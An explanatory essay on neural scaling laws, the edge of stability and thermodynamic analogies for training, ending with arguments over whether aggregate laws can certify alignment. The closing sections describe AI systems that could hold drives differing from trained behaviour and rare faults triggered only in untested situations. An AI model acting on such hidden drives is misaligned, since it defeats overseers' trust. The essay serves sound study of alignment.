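# Aggregate laws of neural networks and what they can say about alignment

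## Gases, scaling laws and the question about alignment

A simple law relates the pressure and temperature of a gas, and we can use it without tracking the molecules whose motion produces them. Large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show a pattern that looks similar. Their average error falls along a smooth curve as they grow, and a formula with five constants describes the curve well, though the computations inside any one network remain mostly unexplained. Some researchers expect a theory of neural networks like thermodynamics, which predicts how a gas will behave without following each molecule. It is a separate and probably harder question whether such a theory could also show that a particular AI system will do what people intend.

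### Pressure without molecules

The law for a thin gas is $pV = MkT$, where $p$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $M$ the number of molecules, $k$ Boltzmann's constant ($1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin), and $T$ the temperature measured from absolute zero. For $10^{22}$ molecules of air in a 0.4-litre bottle at 20 °C, or 293 kelvin, $MkT$ is about 40.4 joules. Dividing by the volume, 0.0004 cubic metres, gives roughly 101,000 pascals, which is ordinary atmospheric pressure. The calculation doesn't use the position or speed of any individual molecule.

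The law can ignore the molecules because there are so many of them. Suppose each molecule contributes some amount of energy to the total, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of the others. The total then has mean $M\mu$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total has variance $M\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{M}\,\sigma$, and its relative fluctuation is

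$$\frac{\sqrt{M}\,\sigma}{M\mu} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

For the kinetic energy of a gas molecule, $\sigma/\mu$ is about 0.8, so the relative fluctuation of the total is close to one over the square root of the number of molecules. It is about 8 per cent with a hundred molecules and about one part in a hundred billion with $10^{22}$, which is far too small for a pressure gauge to register. The argument holds only if the molecules are nearly independent, because contributions that rose and fell together would not average out, however many there were. It also applies only to the total, and the speed of a single molecule is as uncertain in a full bottle as in a nearly empty one.

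### Networks and their loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights or parameters. A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text, cut into words and pieces of words known as tokens, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training starts from random weights. A training program runs the network on real text, measures the error, works out in which direction to change each weight so that the error falls fastest, and moves all the weights a small step that way:

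$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the error and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

The error $L$ is the loss. For a language model, it is the average of $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be zero if the network gave every correct token a probability of one, and 0.69 nats if it gave each a probability of one half. A network that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

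Physicists had to infer the molecules from the behaviour of gases. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neural network researchers can observe the parts of their system directly. The architecture, data, task and learning rule are all explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight at every step. In their view, the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of the interactions among these parts.

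### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Where data was plentiful, the loss depended on the number of parameters $N$ alone. Where the network was large enough, it depended on the number of tokens $D$:

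$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}.$$

Equations of this kind are power laws, and a scaling law is usually a power law that gives the loss as a function of model size, data or computing power. The exponent sets how fast the loss falls. With an exponent of 0.076, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5 per cent, and halving the loss takes about ten thousand times as many parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the result's influence to the many orders of magnitude over which the power law holds, which let a laboratory forecast the loss of an expensive network from cheaper ones.

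The likeness to a gas goes beyond the smooth curve, because the arrangement of a network's parts also hardly mattered. With the number of parameters held roughly fixed, a network of 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Networks of different depths fell on a single curve only when Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, out of the count. Similarly, a gas's pressure is proportional to its temperature only if temperature is measured from absolute zero. Kaplan and colleagues themselves likened their equations to the ideal gas law and hoped for a "statistical mechanics" beneath this "thermodynamics", meaning a theory that would derive the curves from the parts, as physicists derive the gas law from molecules. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reported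 that the reason for the power law in this kind of loss "remains unclear".

### The Chinchilla formula

The equations of 2020 have an obvious flaw, which their authors acknowledged. They fall towards zero as the network grows, and no predictor can reach zero, because people do not write predictably enough. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with

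$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is due to the unpredictability of the text itself. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for having only $N$ parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for training on only $D$ tokens. $A$ and $B$ set the sizes of the two penalties, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

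The group then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model $N^{0.34}$ is about 4,870 and $D^{0.28}$ about 2,520, so

$$L \approx 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{4870} + \frac{410.7}{2520} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94 \text{ nats}.$$

A loss of 1.94 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven for the correct token. Gopher, an older model, used about the same amount of computation with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and the same constants give it a loss of 1.99. The formula therefore predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, which is smaller but was trained on more data. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tasks, though the two runs also differed in some details of the training method.

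The five constants are now history. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program, it turned out, had stopped too early, and rounding of the published exponents had made matters worse. The new fit has $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. For Chinchilla's size and data the two sets of constants compare as follows, in nats:

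| Constants | Floor $E$ | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 2024 | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The total predicted losses differ by less than 2 per cent, but the penalty for limited data has fallen by more than half, and the floor has risen by most of that amount. A formula can therefore predict the loss well even when its separate terms are quite wrong as descriptions of language or networks.

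The error had practical consequences as well. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget 1 per cent more data means 1 per cent fewer parameters. The exchange stops paying where

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

With the 2022 constants, the two sides are 0.028 and 0.046 at Chinchilla's own size, so Chinchilla should have been even smaller and trained on more text. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that those constants imply a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, which their two other methods supported. With the 2024 constants, both sides are 0.028 and the conflict disappears.

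### Where the formula stands now

The ratio of 20 has held up. The parameter counts in the original paper can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2 per cent, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the ratio stays near 20 under all of them. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model has reason to train a smaller one for longer, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

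The shape of the formula has held up less well. Adding two separate penalties implies that extra data helps a small network exactly as much as a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on two large grids of training runs and found that extra data helps large networks more. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power, $L = E + (A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta})^{k}$, and report that this one additional constant reduces the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For runs well beyond the fitted range in both size and data, the average error fell from 5.17 to 0.70 per cent on one grid but only from 2.46 to 2.31 per cent on the other. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalyses the Chinchilla data and finds that flexible regression methods with no built-in power law fit it better than the formula does, although they give much the same advice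 on how to divide a budget between parameters and data.

Marin's *About Delphi* describes a test of how far ahead such a curve can predict. The Marin team, which develops open language models, registered a forecast of the final loss before the largest training run in its Delphi series, which had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less computing power than the run, and the final loss came within 0.2 per cent of the forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, are more pessimistic. They call the Chinchilla form "arguably the most popular", but on four published sets of runs they found rival fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. These fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. Poor fitting explains only part of this spread, since on artificial data two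 fits within 1 per cent of the best possible still disagreed 75-fold.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Near the loss floor, even a small improvement takes much more computation. By the 2024 constants, lowering the loss by 1 per cent at Chinchilla's scale takes about twice the computing power, so a forecast can be very accurate about loss and still lead to a poor estimate of what reaching that loss will cost. Marin's success is also a single forecast, for a run that followed the same recipe as the smaller runs behind it. Loss seems predictable for a well-studied recipe, but the constants seem much less certain than the curve itself. The scale constants in a scaling law also change with the vocabulary and the way the text is split into tokens, whereas Boltzmann's constant is the same for every gas.

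### Two questions

An aggregate quantity, such as loss, is a number that summarises many weights, inputs or networks at once. An aggregate law is a simple equation that relates such quantities, whatever the details beneath. In a neural network, those details are called the microstructure, and they consist of the trained weights and the individual computations they carry out. A compact account of a computation is a description that is much shorter than the network that performs it, but sufficient to predict what it does. For example, the rules of arithmetic are a compact account of a pocket calculator. No one has a compact account of a large language model as a whole, and perhaps none exists.

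Loss gives a partial answer to whether there can be a theory of the aggregates without a compact account of the computations. The loss curves held, and laboratories relied on them, while the computations stayed obscure. Gases are a limited precedent, because physicists have a compact account of a single molecule and there are simply too many molecules to track. Unlike molecules of one kind, weights are also not interchangeable. Randomly shuffling the weights of a trained language model leaves their average and spread unchanged but destroys the model's ability to predict text. It remains open how many other properties of a network obey laws as simple as the one for loss, and whether anyone can derive those laws from the parts.

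The other question is whether a theory of aggregates could show that a given system is aligned. A system is aligned if its dispositions, meaning what it would do across situations, including rare and untested ones, fit what its developers and users intend. A scaling law describes the average error of a family of networks over a large body of text. Alignment is a property of one network, and it can fail in a situation that hardly affects the average. Kaplan and colleagues noted a similar difficulty in 2020, when they remarked that smooth economic growth does not reveal the particular inventions behind it. A good theory of loss could therefore leave the question about alignment unanswered. To answer it, someone would have to find aggregate quantities that constrain dispositions, and a reason to trust those quantities for a single network.

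Both questions bear on a dispute about whether intelligence is more like momentum or biological fitness. In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called the momentum view "realism about rationality". Physicists have an exact equation for momentum and can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness but have no simple equation that gives an organism's fitness from its traits. Scaling laws suggest that the answer may depend on the level of description, since a simple equation describes a language model's loss but there may be none for the computations that produce it.

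## The case for a physics of learning built on aggregate laws

Simon and thirteen colleagues argue that a mathematical theory of training is already taking shape, and they propose to call it learning mechanics, after the branch of physics that deals with motion. The theory would describe how training changes a network and predict coarse statistics of its weights, internal activity and performance. It would not track individual weights, a task they consider close to hopeless in networks with hundreds of billions of them.

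### Five kinds of evidence

Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. One example is the deep linear network, which has no nonlinear steps between its layers, so its output is a product of matrices applied to the input. Its training is still nonlinear in the weights, and the solutions show that it learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

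Other networks become simpler to describe as they grow. Physicists derive the gas law for an infinite number of molecules, and it works well for the finite number in a bottle. Similarly, a theorist can describe the neurons in a network with infinitely wide layers as a population instead of tracking each one. Whether such a network is "lazy" or "rich" depends on how its initial weights shrink as the layers widen. In a lazy network, training barely changes the weights or internal representations, though many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In a rich network, training reshapes the representations to fit the data, as it does in useful networks. Many theorists suspect that real networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues say that this idea would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that no one could get in any other way.

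The remaining evidence is more empirical. Simple laws relate some aggregate quantities, and the best known are the scaling laws for loss. There is a partial theory of hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as step size. Networks with different designs and training data often develop similar internal representations, which suggests a common explanation.

This is still far from a theory of a large language model. Simon and colleagues admit that most aggregate quantities obey no simple law, or at least seem to obey none until someone plots them against the right variable. Their paper's title is a prediction. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, reads the paper as a case for investing in the field.

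They want predictions about the average case. Much of classical learning theory instead proves worst-case bounds, which must hold for every dataset or every function a network could represent. Such bounds can be correct but useless. For example, all the gas molecules in a bottle could gather in the left half, so a worst-case bound on the pressure at the right-hand wall would have to allow for zero, even though with $10^{22}$ molecules the chance of this happening at a given moment is one in $2^{10^{22}}$. An average-case theory gives a definite number, which an experiment can contradict.

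### The edge of stability

One law of this kind needs no fitted constants at all. It concerns the curvature of the loss. Picture the loss as a landscape, with a position for every setting of the weights and a height equal to the loss there. Near a minimum, along a single direction, the height is roughly $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $h$ is the curvature. The slope is $hx$, so a step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, also known as the learning rate, gives

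$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta h x_t = (1-\eta h)\,x_t .$$

Every step multiplies the error by $1-\eta h$. The error shrinks if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which for positive curvature $h$ means $h < 2/\eta$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. With a step size of 0.09, the threshold is 22.2 and each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by $-0.8$, so about 1 per cent of that error is left after twenty steps. With a step size of 0.11, the threshold drops to 18.2 and the multiplier becomes $-1.2$, so after twenty steps the error is 38 times as large as at the start. The shallow direction converges in both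 cases, but the run with the larger step size still diverges.

A real network has millions of directions or more, and its sharpness is the curvature along the most strongly curved one. This equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Cohen and colleagues measured sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set, without random sampling. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 small images. With a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 200. Once the sharpness climbed to 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, as they would in a bowl. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked.

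In a true bowl, the run would have diverged. Here the loss came down again and kept falling in the long term, with many small rises, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above. When the experimenters cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, the sharpness started to rise at once and levelled off at the new threshold. They call the regime where sharpness stays at or just above the threshold the edge of stability, and the rise that leads up to it progressive sharpening.

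They found the same behaviour in eleven network designs, each with two kinds of loss, and in a transformer trained on text. It also appeared when they added momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. Momentum changes the threshold for a bowl to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, where $\beta$ is the fraction carried over, and the sharpness settled at that value instead.

The choice of step size can hold the sharpness far below the level it would otherwise reach. When Cohen and colleagues approximated training with infinitely small steps for VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout training would therefore take a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, for which the threshold is only 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

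Why does the run not diverge? A landscape with two directions gives the idea:

$$\ell(x,y) = c(y) + \tfrac12\, a(y)\,x^2 .$$

The weights oscillate along $x$, and the curvature $a$ in that direction depends on the position $y$. The slope along $y$ contains the term $\tfrac12 a'(y)x^2$, where $a'$ is the rate at which the curvature changes with $y$. As the swings widen, $x^2$ grows, and this term pushes $y$ harder towards lower curvature. Once the curvature is below $2/\eta$, the swings die down and progressive sharpening resumes. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, derived this feedback loop for general losses. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) replaces the jagged path of the weights with a smooth one that represents its average over time. The smooth path accurately predicts where long training runs will go, but computing it takes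 so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks on small datasets.

The exact law holds for full-batch gradient descent, which almost nobody uses in practice. Ordinary training uses a random batch of examples at each step. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness then need not settle at any fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. No one has quantitatively explained progressive sharpening in realistic networks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that it happens only under certain conditions on the initial sharpness and the learning rate.

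Evidence from language models is mixed so far. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) tracks a substitute for sharpness that takes less compute to calculate, using published checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 4 trillion tokens. This measure fell quickly at first and then rose through the rest of training. The result confirms progressive sharpening at a realistic scale, but progressive sharpening is only half of the law. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified version of Muon, a newer training algorithm, on models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. A version of sharpness suited to that algorithm did level off, but it no longer determined how successive updates line up with one another, which needs a separate description. Researchers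 are still studying the general question, for instance in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026).

### Learning rate as temperature

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the most literal attempt at a thermodynamics of training, also uses the two-direction landscape. Earlier research had suggested that the loss landscape of a language model resembles a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downstream. In the formula above, $x$ is the position across the valley and $y$ the position along the river. During training, the model's parameters bounce quickly between the sides and drift slowly downstream. This is analogous to a piston compressing a gas so slowly that the molecules, which move much faster, have time to settle at each position of the piston.

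The noise from random batches plays the part of heat. Suppose it adds a random error of typical size $s$ to the slope at every step. Each step then multiplies the variance $v$ of the position across the valley by $(1-\eta a)^2$ and adds $\eta^2 s^2$. In equilibrium the variance no longer changes, so

$$v = (1-\eta a)^2 v + \eta^2 s^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad v = \frac{\eta s^2}{a(2-\eta a)} .$$

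The variance becomes infinite as $a$ approaches $2/\eta$, which is the edge of stability again. Most directions are much flatter than that, and for them the average extra loss due to the bouncing is

$$\tfrac12 a v \approx \tfrac14\,\eta s^2 .$$

The curvature $a$ cancels out. Steep and shallow directions contribute equally to the loss because the weights fluctuate more in the shallow ones. Physicists call this equipartition. In a warm solid, every vibration has the same average energy, regardless of its stiffness. That energy is proportional to the temperature, just as the extra loss is proportional to the learning rate, so Liu and colleagues identify the learning rate with temperature.

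The identification explains some rules that engineers already used. The noise variance $s^2$ is inversely proportional to the number of examples in a batch, so the extra loss depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, and doubling both leaves it unchanged. Simon and colleagues list scaling the two together as a standard rule for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. For Adam, the usual algorithm for language models, they say the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. The river-valley model gives the same rule, because in its simplified version of Adam the extra loss is proportional to $\eta s$, and $s$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

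To test the main prediction, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 10,000 steps, or about 4.9 billion tokens. They held the learning rate at 0.0006 for most of the run and lowered it at the end to a final value $\eta_{\min}$, which they varied. For the larger final values the loss followed a straight line,

$$L = 3.145 + 110\,\eta_{\min},$$

so that ending at 0.0003 instead of 0.0006 saves about 0.033 nats. Below about 0.00005 the loss went up again. The explanation they offer is that the learning rate had fallen too fast for the weights to stay in equilibrium, as when a metal cools too quickly. From the slope of the line they also work out that about 5 million directions, or 4 per cent of the parameters, are steep valley directions. This number depends on the theory being right, since they didn't count the directions independently.

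In physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer sees. A wide valley leaves more room for the weights than a narrow one, so it has higher entropy, which is $-\tfrac12\ln a$ up to constants. The bouncing pushes the weights along the river towards wider stretches, with an average force of $-\tfrac12 a'(y)\,v$. The same term stabilizes gradient descent at the edge of stability, but here random noise causes the movement across the valley. If the valley narrows downstream, this entropic force could even stop the weights from descending.

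For the language model, the force was close to zero. Without it, the slow progress down the river should depend only on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so doubling the learning rate and halving the number of steps should lead to the same place. Liu and colleagues compared learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, ending every run at 0.0006, and the loss curves nearly coincided. The lower rates did slightly better, which would fit a valley that narrows a little. The runs were short, and the group expects the force could matter more later in training, when valleys may be sharper.

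The evidence for the temperature part of the analogy is stronger than the evidence for the entropy part, but it comes from only one small model. The theory also leaves out momentum and treats the river as straight. The derivation is ordinary algebra about a noisy bowl and doesn't need the thermodynamic names, though the names can help researchers guess what to measure next.

### Entropic forces and symmetry

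A second group uses the word entropy for something else. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, start from the fact that gradient descent moves in jumps. They look for a modified loss such that following its slope continuously leads to the same place as a jump on the original loss. To a first approximation, the modified loss is the original plus

$$S = \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g\rVert^2 ,$$

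where $g$ is the gradient on a random batch and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over batches. A bowl with $\eta h = 0.1$ shows how good the approximation is. One jump multiplies the error by 0.9. Following the original slope for the same time multiplies it by 0.9048, and following the modified slope by 0.9003.

They call $S$ an effective entropy, and training tends to lower it, whereas Liu and colleagues use "entropy" for a quantity that the noise tends to raise. Entropy does not yet have a single meaning and a fixed sign in the theory of training, as it does in thermodynamics.

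The extra term matters most where different weights give the same loss. Suppose a network's output depends only on the product of two weights, $u$ and $v$, and fitting the data requires that product to be 4. Then 1 and 4 fit as well as 2 and 2. But the squared gradient is proportional to $u^2+v^2$, which is 17 for the unequal pair and 8 for the equal one, so the entropic force pushes the weights towards equality. Networks built from the common ReLU neuron, which passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, have a similar symmetry at every neuron. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, without a separate penalty on large weights, the average squared gradient is the same in every layer at any minimum of the modified loss. They regard this as another equipartition law.

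Their experiments agree with the theory in several respects. In a small ReLU network, the gradients became more balanced as $S$ fell, regardless of how the loss changed. In a standard image network, the gradients grew when the learning rate dropped, as expected if the drop weakened the penalty on them. They also prove that in deep linear networks, the entropic force drives separately trained networks to the same internal representations, up to rotation and scale.

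They also propose a cause of progressive sharpening, but only for two-layer linear networks. If some outputs are noisier than others, the entropic force pushes training toward a solution that is sharper than it needs to be to fit the data. In the simplest case, with two inputs, two outputs, and one output's noise variance a hundredth of the other's, their formula gives a total curvature of about 18.7, although a solution with a total curvature of 8 fits equally well. The theory fails in the last phase of some runs, where the sharpness and $S$ rise together, because the landscape is by then so sharp that terms they had neglected dominate. So this version of thermodynamics works best away from the edge of stability, but much full-batch training takes place at that edge.

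### From small networks to large ones

Hyperparameter transfer is the most useful product of learning mechanics so far. The best learning rate for a small network is normally wrong for a large one, and nobody can afford to train a very large network dozens of times to find the right value.

A neuron in a layer of width $n$ sums about $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, the weights are random and independent, so the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, like the fluctuations in a gas. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up in proportion to $n$. A learning rate that suits a narrow network can therefore change a wide one far too much.

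Theorists dealt with this by writing the learning rate as $\eta = \eta_0 n^{c}$ and asking which exponents $c$ keep the changes from vanishing or exploding as $n$ grows. Simon and colleagues explain that every acceptable choice gives either a lazy network or a rich one. Useful networks have to learn features, so they must be rich, and the exponents that make them rich are called the Maximal Update Parameterization. An engineer who uses it can tune $\eta_0$ on a small network and keep the same value for a large one. In a test on transformers of different widths, the best learning rate fell with width under the standard method and stayed nearly constant under the Maximal Update Parameterization.

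The theory doesn't fully explain why it works. It describes the limit of infinite width, but the widths of real networks are far smaller than the sizes of their datasets. Transfer works only if the best settings stop changing at modest widths. Some evidence suggests that a few statistics of the weights settle early and largely determine these settings. Depth is harder because very deep networks have two candidate limits, and it is not yet clear which matters more.

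The threshold $2/\eta$ can be derived, but the exponents in scaling laws still come from fitted curves. No method can reliably predict them in advance from the data and the architecture, and Simon and colleagues regard such a prediction as the decisive test of any theory of scaling. Proposed explanations attribute the exponents to the number of dimensions in which the data vary, to the way networks pack many features into few neurons, or to power laws within the task itself. The design of the network and the training algorithm may also affect them. Until the exponents can be predicted, a laboratory that changes its data substantially has to train a new series of small networks and fit the curve again.

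### Objections and the claims about safety

Simon and colleagues argue that a network, like an animal, needs study at several levels. They are responding to some critics who say that a model's high-level behavior is what matters, and that a theory of weights and gradients is too low-level to explain it. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the effort to identify the features, circuits and algorithms inside a trained network) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Learning mechanics is the furthest from psychology, and they expect interpretability to connect the two.

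This is a substantial concession. Explaining an animal's habits from the laws of motion takes a lot of biology in between, and by their own account interpretability is still largely qualitative and relies on human judgement. So far, simple mathematical laws have turned up mostly at the bottom level. The reply does show that learning mechanics could be worth having even if it never explains behaviour directly.

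Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data instead. A network's abilities come from patterns in its training data, so perhaps the network itself is less interesting. Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs both a theory of the structure in the data and a theory of how a network learns it, and they count both as part of learning mechanics. That is reasonable, but it makes the project much larger. If the data mainly determine the exponents of the scaling laws, as many researchers believe, then the lack of a theory of data also explains why no one can predict those exponents.

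They also consider whether decades without a theory are a bad sign, and point out that large networks are recent and that most sciences took decades to mature. They think it more likely that human scientists will make the breakthroughs with AI's help than that AI systems will work out the theory first.

They bring up safety in this last reply. Unless people trust AI systems to police themselves entirely, some humans will have to oversee them, and a theory that humans can follow would give those overseers "a foot in the door". The theory would also help less directly, through interpretability, which rests on assumptions that nobody has made fully precise. Researchers often assume, for example, that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, or that only a few features are active at once. Learning mechanics could show when such assumptions hold and why training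 produces networks that satisfy them. Simon and colleagues see singular learning theory, a statistical approach with different tools, as having the same goal.

Both claims are about helping the people who oversee and study AI systems, which is much weaker than claiming that aggregate laws could show a system to be aligned. Simon and colleagues write that a mechanics of learning will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own", because meaningful categories are hard to describe mathematically. They give the example of a formula that tells dogs from cats by pixel values, and say that people invented deep learning because such formulas are so hard to write. A formula for "honest" or "harmful" would presumably be no easier to write.

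## The case that aggregate laws cannot show whether a system is aligned

Simon and colleagues stop short of claiming that learning mechanics could show a system to be aligned. Sceptics argue that no theory of aggregates could. Several writers have each supplied part of the argument, and put together it runs like this:

1. Whether a system is aligned depends on what that particular system would do, including in rare situations that nobody has tested.
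2. Aggregate laws fix averages, taken over many inputs and over typical networks.
3. Systems that agree on those averages can still differ in what they would do.
4. Therefore, aggregate laws cannot certify that a particular system is aligned.

The premise about alignment follows from what the word means. Advocates of learning mechanics largely accept the premise about averages. Simon and colleagues write that their theory should not try to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world. They also expect behaviour that many systems share to be simpler to describe than any one system, because it should depend mostly on what the systems have in common. A sceptic would object that the description is simple because it leaves out whatever distinguishes one network from another, and that alignment may depend on what it leaves out.

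Some arithmetic shows how little a rare fault affects an average. Suppose a language model has a loss of 1.94 nats, the figure the 2022 formula gives for Chinchilla, and a fault then raises the loss by 10 nats on one token in a million. On those tokens the probability of the correct answer falls by a factor of about 22,000. The average loss rises by

$$10^{-6}\times 10 = 0.00001 \text{ nats}.$$

A margin of 0.2 per cent, as in the Marin team's forecast, would be about 0.004 nats here, nearly 400 times the effect of the fault. If the situation that triggers the fault never appears in the test text, the fault does not change the average.

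The remaining premise, that systems with the same averages can differ, has to be stronger to support the argument. Two bottles of air at the same pressure also differ in how their molecules are arranged, but physicists don't expect the molecules in either bottle to gather in one half. They assume typicality, which means that a system behaves like almost all systems with the same aggregate quantities. The sceptic therefore has to claim that typicality fails for alignment, and that training produces networks with equal averages but different dispositions often enough to matter. Only experiments on real networks can settle whether that is true.

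### Numbers that convey little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a much narrower complaint about loss in November 2021. In a written debate with Christiano, he said that a percentage fall in loss or perplexity gives "a pretty meaningless concept" of how far the language model GPT-3 was ahead of its predecessor, GPT-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 1.94 nats is a perplexity of about 7.

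The debate was about whether AI progress comes smoothly or in jumps, and the example was EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from unusually little play. Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in percentages and wanted to know how many times more samples or computing power the older system would have needed to catch up. He was right that percentages mislead, since at Chinchilla's scale lowering the loss by just 1 per cent takes about twice the computation. But his preferred measure is also an aggregate quantity, and scaling laws are good for estimating it. His remark therefore supports only the point that we cannot tell from a loss figure what changed in the system. The debate was not about alignment, and how well loss predicts particular abilities is a separate dispute.

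In 2018 Richard Ngo raised an objection closer to safety. He argued that intelligence is more like biological fitness than like momentum. Mathematical models of evolution are true, he said, and can show that species evolve faster when there are predators around, but they don't help anyone build a better bird. He thought similar truths about intelligence, such as that agents with more computing power do better in new environments, were of little use for safety. He was discussing a general theory of intelligence, but his example about computing power is also a fairly good summary of a scaling law.

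Ngo later wrote that his position on the larger question had shifted dramatically, to something very close to the realism he had criticised, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. His change of mind does little to strengthen the case for scaling laws, because someone can expect a deep theory of intelligent agents and still think that "more compute works better" is too shallow to help with safety.

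### Grown systems

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, give a reason to expect systems with similar averages to differ. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book compares training an AI system to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight, which a grower can do without knowing how DNA works. Biologists know a lot about DNA and can link some genes to traits, but they would still struggle to predict from a person's genome how that person will behave across a wide range of conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers know even less about how a model's weights relate to its behaviour.

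They add an example from evolution. Prehistoric people who liked sweet food got more energy and were more likely to survive. For them, a taste for sweetness and a desire for calories would have led to much the same meals. The two would lead to different choices once people could make sucralose, which is sweet but supplies no energy. A biologist who knew only the average calories prehistoric people ate could not have told whether they wanted sweetness or calories. Similarly, more than one set of internal drives could produce the behaviour that a model is rewarded for during training.

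Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers will almost certainly fail to give AI systems drives that stay in line with human well-being outside the training environment. The argument against aggregate laws depends only on the much weaker claim that the averages do not determine a system's drives, which the sucralose example illustrates well.

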